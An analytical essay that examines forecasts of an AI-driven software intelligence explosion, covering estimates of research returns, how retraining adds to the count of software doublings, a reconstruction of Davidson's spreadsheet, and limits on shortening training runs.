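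In logarithmic terms, the small-scale rate is 44% of the frontier rate. Davidson and Houlden's correction for fixed hardware reduces r to 56% of its previous value, so the newer evidence supports a correction of about that size or somewhat larger. Using 44% instead would lower r from 3 to 1.3, before any allowance for the easiest ideas running out, and give an N of about 14. The comparison is rough because progress on small models may not match progress on a frontier-sized model whose scale stays fixed.

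Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only until they match the available training computation. Suppose both are measured on the same scale and a developer has 100 units of computation. Improving the algorithms from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but improving them from 100 to 1,000 doesn't help until the developer gets more chips. Software progress that had seemed fast would suddenly stop making AI a better researcher, so r would fall to zero and the pace would never double again.

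Data could impose a similar limit. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If companies bought that data or collected it from people, estimates of r include gains that AI researchers couldn't reproduce by thinking harder, so the correct r would be lower and N higher.

How much higher depends on which data matter. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering poor text out of pretraining data gives a one-off benefit. They think developers may find it easier to keep expanding the data used after pretraining, and that AI systems could help design the tasks later models practise on. Automation would then speed up data production along with other parts of AI research, so the need for more data needn't lower r. They also cite an earlier argument that most algorithmic progress lets models make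 better use of existing data. If so, a shortage of data would have little effect on N.

### The strength of the feedback loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI already improves research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or hardware. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. On recent trends, raising the index by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency.

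By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both been tripling each year, so a given percentage increase in effort supports the same percentage increase in efficiency. Progress can therefore accelerate by itself only if one more point of capability raises research effort by at least 15%.

The best available figures fall short of that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

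Even 9% is probably too high. The fourfold gain comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would give at most about 4% per point. Work on individual tasks is also only part of research, so total research effort probably rises by less than each engineer's productivity.

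However, the threshold is as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that covers only pretraining algorithms. They also list a 2026 estimate that all software improvements together raise efficiency tenfold a year. Substituting that number and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than before, each unit of effort may be producing less progress than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold.

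The gain per point is also probably increasing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In a comparison by Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.

None of this measures N directly, because people still direct AI research and N describes progress after full automation. But the same growth rates provide another estimate of r. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling training efficiency is worth two software doublings and that labour contributes half of research input. Under these assumptions, if efficiency triples each year, r is almost exactly 1 and the pace never doubles. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, r is about 2.1, and N is 6.4 if p is 0.3.

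## How a retraining step adds to the count

The formula for N assumes that AI systems become better researchers as soon as they find better software. In his retraining note for Forethought, Davidson instead splits AI progress into two alternating steps. First, AI systems improve the software. Then the developer uses it to train a new model, which starts the next round of improvements. To double the pace of progress, both steps have to take half as long.

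Suppose each cycle consists of 12 months of research and three months of training. This roughly matches early 2025, when, by Davidson's estimate, frontier models came out one to two years apart. After five software doublings, research is twice as fast and takes six months. But if training still takes three months, the cycle shrinks only from 15 months to nine, so progress is 1.67 times as fast. If research then doubles in speed again, the cycle takes six months. However fast research gets, the cycle can't be shorter than the three months of training.

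To reach 7.5 months, half the original cycle, the developer must also cut training to 1.5 months. One more doubling of training efficiency makes this possible, if the developer uses it to finish sooner rather than to train a more capable model. This extra doubling speeds up training without making the AIs better at research, so the pace doubles after six software doublings instead of five. In general, retraining raises the number of software doublings needed from N to N + 1.

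Davidson assumes that research and training never overlap, although in practice researchers keep working while a model trains. Overlap would shorten every cycle, but it wouldn't change the count. If research and training both take half as long, any overlap also halves, so the whole cycle still takes half as long.

A developer wouldn't have to halve the training run every time research became twice as fast. In the example, keeping the run at three months instead of halving it adds only a month and a half to each cycle at first. But if the run shrinks more slowly than research time, it takes up a growing share of the cycle, so sustained acceleration requires both to shrink at the same rate.

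### The delay in months

The table shows how much the extra doubling adds to different counts and converts those counts into time. It uses the growth model without a ceiling and assumes that the first software doubling always takes one month.

| N | N + 1 | Increase in the count | Months to infinite software, no retraining | Months to infinite software, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 2.0 | 3.4 |
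| 2 | 3 | 50% | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 20% | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 11 | 10% | 14.9 | 16.4 |
| 20 | 21 | 5% | 29.4 | 30.8 |

The delay is about 1.4 months in every row. In this model, each extra doubling in the count adds roughly 1.44 times the length of the first doubling, whatever the count was before. Davidson concludes that retraining slows the fastest scenarios most. Under his rule, retraining does lengthen them by the largest proportion, but it adds about six weeks to both a two-month explosion and a 29-month one.

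These figures apply when the length of the first doubling is held fixed and training has been getting shorter all along. Davidson's own simulations, which start with a training run of 30 or 100 days, give longer delays.

### The rule as an exponent

Davidson and Houlden add the rule to their simulation of progress after full automation. Without retraining, each software doubling takes 2^e times as long as the one before, where:

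e = p(1/r − 1)

When progress accelerates, e is negative and N is −1/e. To replace N with N + 1, they replace e with:

e / (1 + |e|)

When r is 2.5 and p is 0.3, e is −0.18 and N is 5.6. Retraining changes the exponent to −0.153 and raises the count to 6.6 doublings. Each doubling then takes 10% less time than the one before, compared with 12% less without retraining.

Davidson and Houlden make a sign error in the reciprocal of N, which leads them to swap two intermediate formulas, so that each is given for the wrong case. The formula they give for acceleration would turn 5.6 doublings into 4.6, as if retraining made progress accelerate faster. The error doesn't affect this final formula, because its absolute value gives the version they intended in both cases.

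The paper's final formula also has λ printed where p should be. At their median values, λ is twice p, so with r at 2.5 the printed formula gives a count of 3.8 instead of 6.6.

### When progress is slowing down

If r is below 1, each software doubling takes longer than the last, and the useful count is the number of doublings it takes for the pace to halve. Davidson and Houlden argue that retraining raises this count by one as well. As progress slows, the developer has time for longer training runs. A run that lasts twice as long provides twice the effective training compute, which partly makes up for the slower research.

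For example, if r is 0.7 and p is 0.3, the pace would halve after 7.8 doublings without retraining and after 8.8 with it. Each doubling would take 9.3% longer than the one before without retraining, and 8.2% longer with it. If r is exactly 1, e is zero and retraining changes nothing, because the pace and the length of a training run both stay constant.

Retraining therefore dampens both acceleration and deceleration. This matters for the simulation because about 40% of its runs start with r below 1, and even runs that accelerate at first slow down later as software approaches its ceiling.

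### Results of the simulation

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation with and without the new exponent. The table shows the share of runs in which several years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, happened within a short period.

| Progress and period | No retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within one year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years of progress within one year | 17% | 19% |
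| At least 3 years of progress within four months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years of progress within four months | 12% | 14% |

Retraining appears to make very fast progress slightly more likely, the opposite of what one would expect from the two-step argument. Random variation could explain some of this. Davidson and Houlden's main results also leave out retraining, and they are 57% and 18% for the one-year periods, compared with 56% and 17% here.

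The differences are small because the largest influence on the first year, the one-off jump in pace at full automation, is the same in both versions. Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the initial pace already allows for training time, so the new exponent only affects how the pace changes afterwards. At their median values of r and p, this exponent raises N from 20 to 21.

There may also be a more systematic reason for the slight increase. The adjusted exponent is always below 1, so no doubling can take more than twice as long as the one before, however close software is to its ceiling. In the earlier example with a ceiling 50 doublings away, the adjusted exponent means the 45th doubling comes 13.4 months after full automation instead of 11.8, but the 48th comes after 16 months instead of 18.

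That result is hard to defend. By the 48th doubling, the pace has fallen back to roughly where it began, so training runs are about as long as they were at the start. A developer that shortened its runs and then lengthened them again should be no further ahead than one that never had to retrain. The rule overstates the benefit of longer runs near the ceiling, which may have pushed some simulations past the ten-year mark.

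### The cost of finding the extra doubling

The N + 1 rule also leaves out part of what retraining adds to the count when progress accelerates. The correction below is not in either Forethought paper, but it uses their growth model.

AI systems have to do research to find the doubling that shortens training, as with any other discovery, and finding it makes the next discovery harder. The N + 1 rule correctly assumes that this doubling adds nothing to the AI workforce, but wrongly assumes that it makes later discoveries no harder.

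With r at 2.5 and p at 0.3 again, the rule gives 6.6 doublings. The AI workforce has doubled 5.6 times by then, which would by itself make progress 3.17 times as fast. But software has doubled 6.6 times, and β is 0.12 for these values, so ideas are harder to find, which multiplies the pace by 0.58. Progress is therefore 3.17 × 0.58, or 1.84, times as fast as at the start, so the pace hasn't quite doubled yet.

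The exact count follows from three relationships, in which T is the duration of a training run and ∝ means "is proportional to":

- Pace of software progress: g ∝ L^p · S^(−p/r)
- AI labour: L ∝ S · T
- Training duration: T ∝ 1/g

The pace equation comes from the growth model, with β written as p/r. S now stands for all the software improvements the AIs have found, including those the developer uses to shorten training. In the labour equation, halving the length of the training run cancels one doubling of software, because the new model receives half the effective training compute. The last relationship is Davidson's requirement that training take half as long whenever the pace doubles.

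Substituting the second and third relationships into the first gives:

g ∝ (S/g)^p · S^(−p/r)

Collecting the powers of g on the left gives:

g^(1+p) ∝ S^(p−p/r)

The exponent on the right is 1/N, so g is proportional to S raised to the power 1/(N(1 + p)). The pace therefore doubles after N(1 + p) software doublings, not N + 1. When r is 2.5 and p is 0.3, that is 7.2 doublings instead of 6.6.

The number of extra doublings is Np, which equals r/(r − 1). When r is very large, ideas hardly get harder to find, and the number is close to one. It rises to 1.7 when r is 2.5 and to six when r is 1.2. A low r adds more doublings because each discovery used to shorten training makes later discoveries much harder, and the workforce grows only slightly faster than the difficulty.

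The count would be exactly N + 1 if the doubling used to shorten training didn't make research harder. In the equations, the difficulty of finding ideas would then depend on S · T, which counts only the improvements that make AIs better researchers. This could happen if developers had a separate supply of ideas for shortening training, such as engineering work that keeps more of the chips busy, and if using those ideas didn't make the rest of AI research harder.

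However, N(1 + p) is the more consistent choice for a model that takes its r from Epoch's computer-vision data. Those data measure exactly the kind of gain that a developer uses to shorten training. Such gains required more and more research effort, and that effort would be the same whether a developer later used them to build a better model or to finish training sooner.

In both versions, the condition for acceleration is still that r is above 1. N is finite and positive only under that condition, and adding one to N or multiplying it by 1 + p keeps it finite and positive. This supports Davidson's conclusion that retraining doesn't stop progress from accelerating, as long as developers can keep shortening their training runs.

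In the simulation, the correction would replace e with e/(1 + p). The same formula covers both acceleration and deceleration without an absolute value. The next table applies it to the example with a ceiling 50 doublings away.

| Result | No retraining | e / (1 + \|e\|) | e / (1 + p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software doublings in the first year | 45 | 40 | 33 |
| Fastest pace, relative to the start | 12 times | 9 times | 7 times |
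| Length of the last doubling before the ceiling | 6.5 years | 3 months | 2.4 years |

The corrected exponent lowers the peak further and removes most of the artificial boost near the ceiling. Progress is still very rapid in this example, where r starts high. Thirty-three doublings in a year is about eight years of software progress at the recent rate of four a year.

### Which scenarios slow down most

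The corrected rule multiplies N by 1 + p, so retraining increases N by the same proportion, p, whatever the value of r. Under Davidson's rule, the proportional increase is 1/N, so it is largest when progress would otherwise accelerate fastest.

| r | p | N | N + 1 | N(1 + p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 20 | 21 (5% more) | 26 (30% more) |
| 2.5 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 6.6 (18% more) | 7.2 (30% more) |
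| 3.6 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 5.6 (22% more) | 6.0 (30% more) |
| 2.5 | 0.15 | 11.1 | 12.1 (9% more) | 12.8 (15% more) |
| 3.6 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 (43% more) | 3.7 (60% more) |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 2 (100% more) | 2 (100% more) |

For a given p, retraining slows a fast acceleration (high r) and a gradual one (low r) by the same proportion, so the gradual one loses more calendar time. If the first doubling takes one month and p is 0.3, the time to infinite software rises from 8.5 to 10.9 months when r is 2.5, and from 29 to 38 months when r is 1.2.

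Davidson's claim still holds for scenarios that are fast because p is high. A high p means extra AI labour speeds up research a great deal, so giving up some of that labour to shorten training slows research considerably. In his most aggressive scenario, where the count rises from one to two, the two rules agree if p is exactly 1 and ideas never get harder to find. Within Davidson and Houlden's range for p, the increase is between 15% and 60%.

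The correction therefore matters most for the slower scenarios. The two rules in the table differ most at Davidson and Houlden's median values, an r of 1.2 and a p of 0.3. Davidson, however, describes the effect of retraining as "surprisingly small", and under his rule it is almost negligible when r is close to 1.

### Counting in the same units

Both rules are based on the assumption that halving the training run uses up one software doubling. But the developer halves the run by giving up one doubling of training efficiency, which Davidson and Houlden count as about two software doublings. So Davidson adds one doubling of training efficiency to five software doublings, though these are different units.

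Let m be the number of software doublings the developer gives up each time the pace of progress doubles. If the developer loses the full value of the training gain, m is 2. Obstacles to shorter training runs would raise m, and ways of improving a model without retraining it would lower m.

However, the developer may not lose the full value. Davidson and Houlden's figure of two includes half a doubling for reductions in the compute needed to run models. This reasoning comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind paper, which found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Eth and Davidson explain that if researchers can reach the same performance with a smaller model, that model also needs less data. Training then takes less compute because both the model and the dataset are smaller, while running the model takes less compute only because the model is smaller.

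A doubling of training efficiency of this kind makes an equally capable model about 30% smaller, so the same hardware can run about 1.4 times as many copies. The developer keeps this benefit even after using the gain to shorten training, because the new model is still smaller than the old one. The developer loses only the other one and a half doublings, so m is about 1.5.

Even this number depends on a rough conversion between capability and copies. Davidson and Houlden's evidence for the figure of two gives values from 1.7 to 2.5. Subtracting the half doubling that the developer keeps puts m between 1.2 and 2.

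To include m in the equations, AI labour becomes proportional to S · T^m, so that halving the training run cancels m software doublings. The two rules then become:

- N + m, if the spent doublings don't make research harder
- N(1 + pm), if they do

The table applies these formulas to Davidson's central estimate of five, which corresponds to an r of 3 and a p of 0.3. The times again assume that the first doubling takes one month and that there is no ceiling. Without retraining, software would reach infinity after 7.7 months.

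| m | N + m | Months to infinite software | N(1 + pm) | Months to infinite software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| 1.5 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 7.25 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 10.6 | 8 | 12.0 |

Changing the units and allowing for harder research raise the count by similar amounts. Together they raise Davidson's figure from six to about seven or eight, so retraining increases the original count by 45% to 60% instead of 20%. That increase is still modest compared with the uncertainty in N.

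The size of m also depends on what developers are trying to achieve. Davidson and Houlden's alternative estimate of r leaves out capability gains. On that measure, developers lose nothing by using every training gain to shorten training, so m is zero and retraining leaves N unchanged. But training runs would then shrink much faster than the pace of research requires, which would give developers a strong reason to use most of the gain to make models more capable instead.

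## A simulation that starts with a 100-day training run

Davidson assumes in his N + 1 rule that training runs have been getting shorter all along. In the same Forethought note, he simulates a less favourable case, in which a training run still lasts 100 days when AI takes over AI research. Retraining then makes the explosion take about three times as long, instead of 20% longer.

The simulation is a spreadsheet. On day zero, a developer has just trained the first AI that can do all AI research, using 10^29 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) over 100 days. The developer then uses half of the same hardware's computing power to run AIs that look for better algorithms, and the other half to keep training the model. Research and training happen at the same time, whereas in the argument for N + 1 they alternate.

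Davidson assumes that the amount of research the AIs do per day is proportional to the total effective training compute their model has received. Better algorithms increase the effective compute from each additional FLOP of training, so the total grows faster and the AIs find the next algorithms sooner.

At the start of the simulation, AIs using half of the computing power would take about 60 days to do as much research as everyone had done before them. Algorithms at first double in efficiency about once a month, which Davidson estimates is roughly ten times the pace of early 2025.

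The model itself improves slowly at first, because a few more weeks of training add little to the original 100 days. Its total effective training compute rises to 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP after 60 days, 2.5 × 10^29 after 100 days and 13 × 10^29 after 200 days.

A second version of the spreadsheet has no training step, so a better algorithm makes the AIs more productive as soon as they find it. Davidson compares how long software takes to become infinitely good in each version.

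| N | First software doubling, if the AI workforce stayed fixed | Months to infinity, no retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 months | 3 | 10 | Not given |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining multiplies the time by 3 to 3.5 when the first run takes 100 days, and by 2 to 2.5 when it takes 30 days. The multiplier barely depends on N. Under the N + 1 rule, by contrast, retraining would lengthen the process by 23% when N is 4.3 and by 67% when N is 1.5.

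### The spreadsheet as two equations

Davidson describes the spreadsheet in words and gives some of its results, but not its formulas. The following equations are a reconstruction for the case where N is 3, with time measured in days:

- Research: dx/dt = E/60
- Training: dE/dt = x^1.5/200

Here x is all the research done so far and E is the model's effective training compute, in units of 10^29 FLOP. Both start at 1.

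The 60 in the first equation is the number of days the original AIs would take to double cumulative research. The 200 in the second is the number of days half of the computing power would take to deliver one unit of training with the first run's algorithms, because all of it took 100 days. The term x^1.5 is the training efficiency of the current algorithms. Its exponent is the returns to software R&D, r, because doubling x doubles efficiency 1.5 times.

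| Day | E in Davidson's table | E in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 13 | 13 |

The reconstruction reaches infinity after about 15 months, compared with 16 in the spreadsheet. With exponents of 1.3, 2 and 3, it matches the other columns less closely, giving 25, 7.7 and 4.0 months instead of 27, 10 and 4.6. For the 30-day run with N at 3, the 200 becomes 60 and the reconstruction gives 8.7 months instead of 10.

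The reconstruction is always somewhat faster, probably because a spreadsheet moves forward in steps of a day or more and holds productivity constant within each step, which slightly delays growth. Without retraining, the equations give 3.9 months when N is 3, compared with Davidson's 5.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a direct relationship between training and research:

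E² = 0.24 · x^2.5 + 0.76

The constant 0.76 comes from the long first run. It is the larger term for about the first month, when new algorithms have little effect on a model that has already trained for 100 days. Later it becomes negligible, and E grows as x^1.25.

### Figures that do not fit

Davidson writes that effective training compute has risen 100-fold after 200 days, but his table shows a 13-fold rise. In the reconstruction, a 100-fold rise takes about 285 days. He also writes that the AIs are more than three times as productive after 100 days, while the table shows them 2.5 times as productive.

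He may have written these sentences about a faster version of the spreadsheet. If N is 2, the equations give a 3.7-fold rise after 100 days and a rise of more than 100-fold after 200. That version also fits his statement that each FLOP of training is worth four of the original ones after 60 days, because an exponent of 2 gives a fourfold gain once cumulative research has doubled.

The version without retraining has a more important discrepancy. Davidson says that it uses all of the computing power for research, which should make research twice as fast at the start as in the version with retraining. But he also says that software would take 35 days to double in both versions if the AI workforce stayed fixed, which requires equal research speeds. Using all of the computing power would cut the 35 days to about 18.

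His results agree better with equal speeds. If research were twice as fast, the equations would reach infinity in two months without retraining, which is much further from his result of five months. Retraining would then multiply the time by more than seven, because the developer would also give up half of the research.

The last mismatch is in the row for N = 2, where the first software doubling takes 1.1 months, but the method that reproduces the other three rows gives 0.8. Research in that row seems to start about a quarter more slowly, which would also explain why its times with and without retraining are both longer than the reconstruction predicts.

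The main result holds in every version of the calculation. A long first training run delays the explosion far more than one extra software doubling would.

### Continued training and training from scratch

Davidson's note is about whether the need to train from scratch would block an explosion, but his spreadsheet simulates a developer who never starts again. He calls the process "continuous retraining", but the model keeps everything it gained from the first 10^29 FLOP, and each day's training adds to it. Even if the AIs discovered nothing, another 200 days of training would double the total.

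Training from scratch is slower because each new model has to make up for all the training the developer discards. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Epoch's *Estimating Idea Production*, made a version of the spreadsheet with training from scratch, but Davidson doesn't give its results.

In a simple variant of the reconstruction, the developer uses half of the computing power to train a new model every 100 days, with the best algorithms available when the run begins, while the best existing model does the research. The run that begins on day zero produces a model only half as good as the original, so the developer discards it. The second run begins on day 100 with better algorithms and produces a model 2.2 times as productive as the original.

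| Day | Productivity with continued training | Productivity with 100-day runs from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13 times | 2.2 times |
| 300 | 160 times | 4.5 times |
| 400 | 31,000 times | 11 times |

With no retraining, the AIs become ten times as productive after about two months. This takes about six months with continued training and 13 months with training from scratch. The example is deliberately rigid and isn't a substitute for Erdil's results. A real developer would vary the length of the training runs and the share of computing power they receive.

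Progress still accelerates when models are trained from scratch, though not starting with the first run. The model that arrives on day 300 is about twice as productive as its predecessor, and the one that arrives on day 400 is about 2.5 times as productive as the day-300 model. The next run would multiply productivity by a further 2.7, bringing it to about 30 times the original. Productivity never becomes infinite, however long the process continues.

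This follows from Ord's result about generation times. In the two equations, every FLOP of training makes the AIs more productive immediately. Nothing limits how many times the gains can build on each other within a week, so E can reach infinity. With 100-day runs, at most four new models arrive in 400 days. Each one improves on the last by a finite amount, so the total improvement is finite.

Training from scratch could produce infinite growth only if the runs became shorter fast enough. If each run took half as long as the one before, starting with 100, 50 and 25 days, infinitely many runs would take 200 days in total. Runs of 100, 50, 33 and 25 days, where the tenth takes ten days and the hundredth takes one, also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so infinitely many wouldn't fit into a finite time. By Ord's criterion, only the first sequence allows infinite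 growth.

The "months to infinity" in Davidson's table therefore depend on continued training. If a developer trains from scratch and can't keep shortening its runs, progress doesn't reach infinity in a finite time, so the useful comparison is how long the AIs take to reach a given level.

### Sudden and gradual automation

Davidson attributes the gap between the spreadsheet and the N + 1 rule to when developers shorten their training runs. The spreadsheet starts with research ten times as fast as in early 2025 but training as slow as before. If AI takes over research gradually, progress will also speed up gradually, and developers will shorten their runs along the way. By the time research is ten times as fast, training will hold progress back less. The spreadsheet is therefore a better guide if automation is sudden and unexpected, and the N + 1 rule is better if it is gradual.

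His 30-day results support this explanation, because the shorter first run reduces the delay from about threefold to about twofold. A stronger test is to assume in the reconstruction that training also became ten times as fast when research did, so the first run would take ten days. With N at 3, software would then become infinitely good in 5.3 months instead of 3.9. That is about a third longer, which matches the increase from three to four under the N + 1 rule.

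The close match is partly luck, because after such a short first run, continued training soon adds far more computation than the model started with, and the N + 1 rule leaves out this benefit. But the test confirms that the length of the first run makes a large difference.

Recent experience lies somewhere between sudden and gradual automation. By Anthropic's own count, Claude came to lead about a quarter of the company's AI research within six months. Automation there is arriving in stages, which gives developers some warning, but six months is only enough time for two three-month training runs.

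### The spreadsheet has a p of 1

The length of the first run explains only part of the delay. The rest comes from an assumption that Davidson doesn't discuss in his explanation. In the spreadsheet, AIs that are twice as productive do exactly twice as much research, so p is 1. The values of N in his table confirm this, because the formula for N gives the same values, 4.3, 3, 2 and 1.5, when p is 1 and r is 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 3, respectively.

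Retraining slows progress more when p is high. Late in the explosion, E grows as x^1.25. The pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to E/x, so it grows as x^0.25. Training efficiency, which measures how good the algorithms are, grows as x^1.5. The pace is therefore proportional to efficiency raised to the power 0.25/1.5, or one sixth, so efficiency must double six times before the pace doubles.

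Without retraining, software would have to double three times. With retraining, the count tends to 2r/(r − 1) for other values of r too, which is 2N when p is 1. This agrees with the N(1 + p) rule and is higher than N + 1 whenever N is above 1. The N(1 + p) rule assumes that the time needed to double E falls in proportion as research speeds up. This holds in the spreadsheet, even though it includes no decision to shorten training.

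The delay comes partly from doubling the count and partly from the length of the first training run. When N is 3, doubling the count alone would double the time to infinity, from 3.9 to 7.9 months. Starting with a 100-day run almost doubles it again, to 15 months. Starting with a 30-day run adds only about 10%, which is why Davidson's multiplier falls to about two. Starting with a 24-day run would add nothing, leaving the time exactly doubled.

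Writing the equations in terms of training efficiency, A, allows for the lower values of p that Davidson and Houlden use:

- Research: dA/dt = 0.025 · E^p · A^(1−p/r)
- Training: dE/dt = A/200

These are the same as the original pair when p is 1 and r is 1.5. The next table compares two values of p, with N at 5.6 and the same initial pace of research for both. In the 30-day column, 60 again replaces 200.

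| p | r | Months to infinity, no retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 30 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 13 | 10 |

A 100-day first run makes the explosion take four times as long if p is 1, but only about 1.7 times as long if p is 0.3. So even if automation is sudden, the threefold delay in Davidson's spreadsheet is probably too large for the p that he and Houlden consider most likely. The increase at p = 0.3 is still much more than 20%, and training from scratch would add to it, because these equations assume continued training.

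### An explosion in under ten months

Davidson concludes from the spreadsheet that, with retraining and a 100-day first run, an explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months. He says it would take longer "unless very extreme parameter values are used". With a 30-day first run, the corresponding figure is seven months.

In his table, the ten-month boundary falls at N = 2, the lowest value in his rough range. His central estimate, N = 5, isn't in the table, but the reconstruction gives about 29 months for it, compared with eight months without retraining.

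Using a more realistic p shortens these times but doesn't change the conclusion. With p at 0.3 and a 100-day first run, the explosion takes a little over ten months even if r is 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. If p is also at the top of its range, 0.6, it takes about seven months.

Faster research would help less when models must be retrained. If the AIs could double cumulative research in 30 days instead of 60, the time without retraining would halve. With retraining and an N of 3, the time would fall only from 15 months to ten, because the hardware would still train the model at the same rate.

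Davidson says an explosion could still finish within ten months if training runs have already shrunk to a month or less by the time AI takes over research, or if the AIs improve quickly through better runtime efficiency and other changes to a finished model. The version with retraining leaves out such changes.

The ten months also refer to the time until software becomes infinitely good, and the effects would be large well before then. In the reconstruction with an N of 3 and a 100-day first run, the AIs are ten times as productive after six months, about 180 times as productive after ten months, and more than a million times as productive after 14 months, four weeks before the equations reach infinity.

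## How far training runs can be shortened

In his retraining note for Forethought, Davidson's step from five software doublings to six assumes that a run that needs half the computation takes half the time. He mentions only in brackets that this requires developers to "parallelise training sufficiently". If they can't, he writes, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

On a fixed set of chips, the condition holds as long as every chip stays busy. But some calculations have to wait for the results of others. As better algorithms cut the work in a training run, the same chips have less to share, and eventually some sit idle. Further cuts in computation then save less time. That raises m, the number of software doublings given up each time the pace doubles, above the earlier figure of about 1.5.

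### Updates that have to happen in order

A model learns through a long series of updates. In each one, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers based on its errors. Each update must finish before the next can begin.

Chips can share the work within a batch. Doubling a small batch makes each update more accurate, so the model needs about half as many. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, the extra text mostly repeats information that the batch already contains. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of language models and found that a formula from 2018 describes this trade-off well. For a batch of size B and a critical batch size B_crit:

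- Tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B/B_crit)
- Updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + B_crit/B)

| Batch size, relative to critical | Tokens needed, relative to the minimum | Updates needed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Increasing the batch size from the critical batch size to ten times that cuts the number of updates by less than half, while the amount of text needed rises more than fivefold. Training requires a minimum number of updates no matter how large the batch is.

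The critical batch size depends mainly on how much data the model trains on. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and found that larger models had almost the same critical batch size as smaller ones when the amount of data stayed the same. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of data, so four times the data allows a batch about twice as large.

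This makes large training runs easier to speed up with more chips but harder to shorten by using less data. If a better algorithm halves the data, the critical batch size and the number of updates each fall by about 29%. If the algorithm instead makes the model smaller and leaves the data unchanged, the number of updates hardly falls. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that the number of updates needed to reach a given performance depends on the amount of data but barely on model size.

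These experiments kept the training method broadly the same, so they don't show how the critical batch size would change if AIs invented better methods. Older work linked the critical batch size to how well the model predicts text. If so, a model that became equally capable with half the data could use the same batch size and would need half as many updates. Bergsma and colleagues found that their results fit better if the critical batch size depends on the amount of data instead.

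### Delays between chips

The number of updates limits how far a training run can be shortened only if each update already takes as little time as possible. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates this minimum time. A model processes text one layer at a time, and the chips need about nine microseconds to complete one multiplication and exchange the result, however small the multiplication is. A model with 100 layers needs 400 multiplications in sequence per update, which takes 3.6 milliseconds.

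Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a batch of four million tokens. At that size, their formulas imply that the 10^29 FLOP run in Davidson's simulation needs about 144 million updates, which would take at least six days with any number of chips. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. The same formulas imply a minimum of ten hours for a run of that size.

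Well before this, chips start to waste time waiting for data to move between them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that on Nvidia's H100 chips, a three-month run becomes noticeably less efficient above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The largest efficient run grows with the square of its duration, so a run half as long can be only a quarter as large.

By this estimate, developers could shorten a 100-day run the size of Grok 4's to about two days on the same chips before the chips became much less efficient. But Davidson's 10^29 FLOP run is already about four times too large for H100s to handle efficiently in 100 days.

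These limits could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. They depend heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows with the computation in a run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cautiously assume it grows with the sixth root of that computation. Using a cube-root rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek instead raises the limit for an efficient three-month run from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Bergsma and colleagues' result implies a fourth root, between the two, if developers increase data and model size together.

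The next table converts each kind of limit into a value of m. The conversions use formulas from these papers but do not appear in any of them. The last column gives the corrected count, N(1 + pm), for Davidson's central case, where N is 5 and p is 0.3.

| What limits the speed of training | Doublings of training efficiency needed to halve the run | m | Software doublings until the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
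| Computation alone | 1 | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| Moving data between chips | 1.1 to 1.2 | 1.7 to 1.8 | 7.6 to 7.7 |
| Minimum time per update, cautious batch sizes | 2 | 3 | 9.5 |
| Minimum time per update, Bergsma and colleagues' batch sizes | 2.6 | 3.9 | 10.8 |

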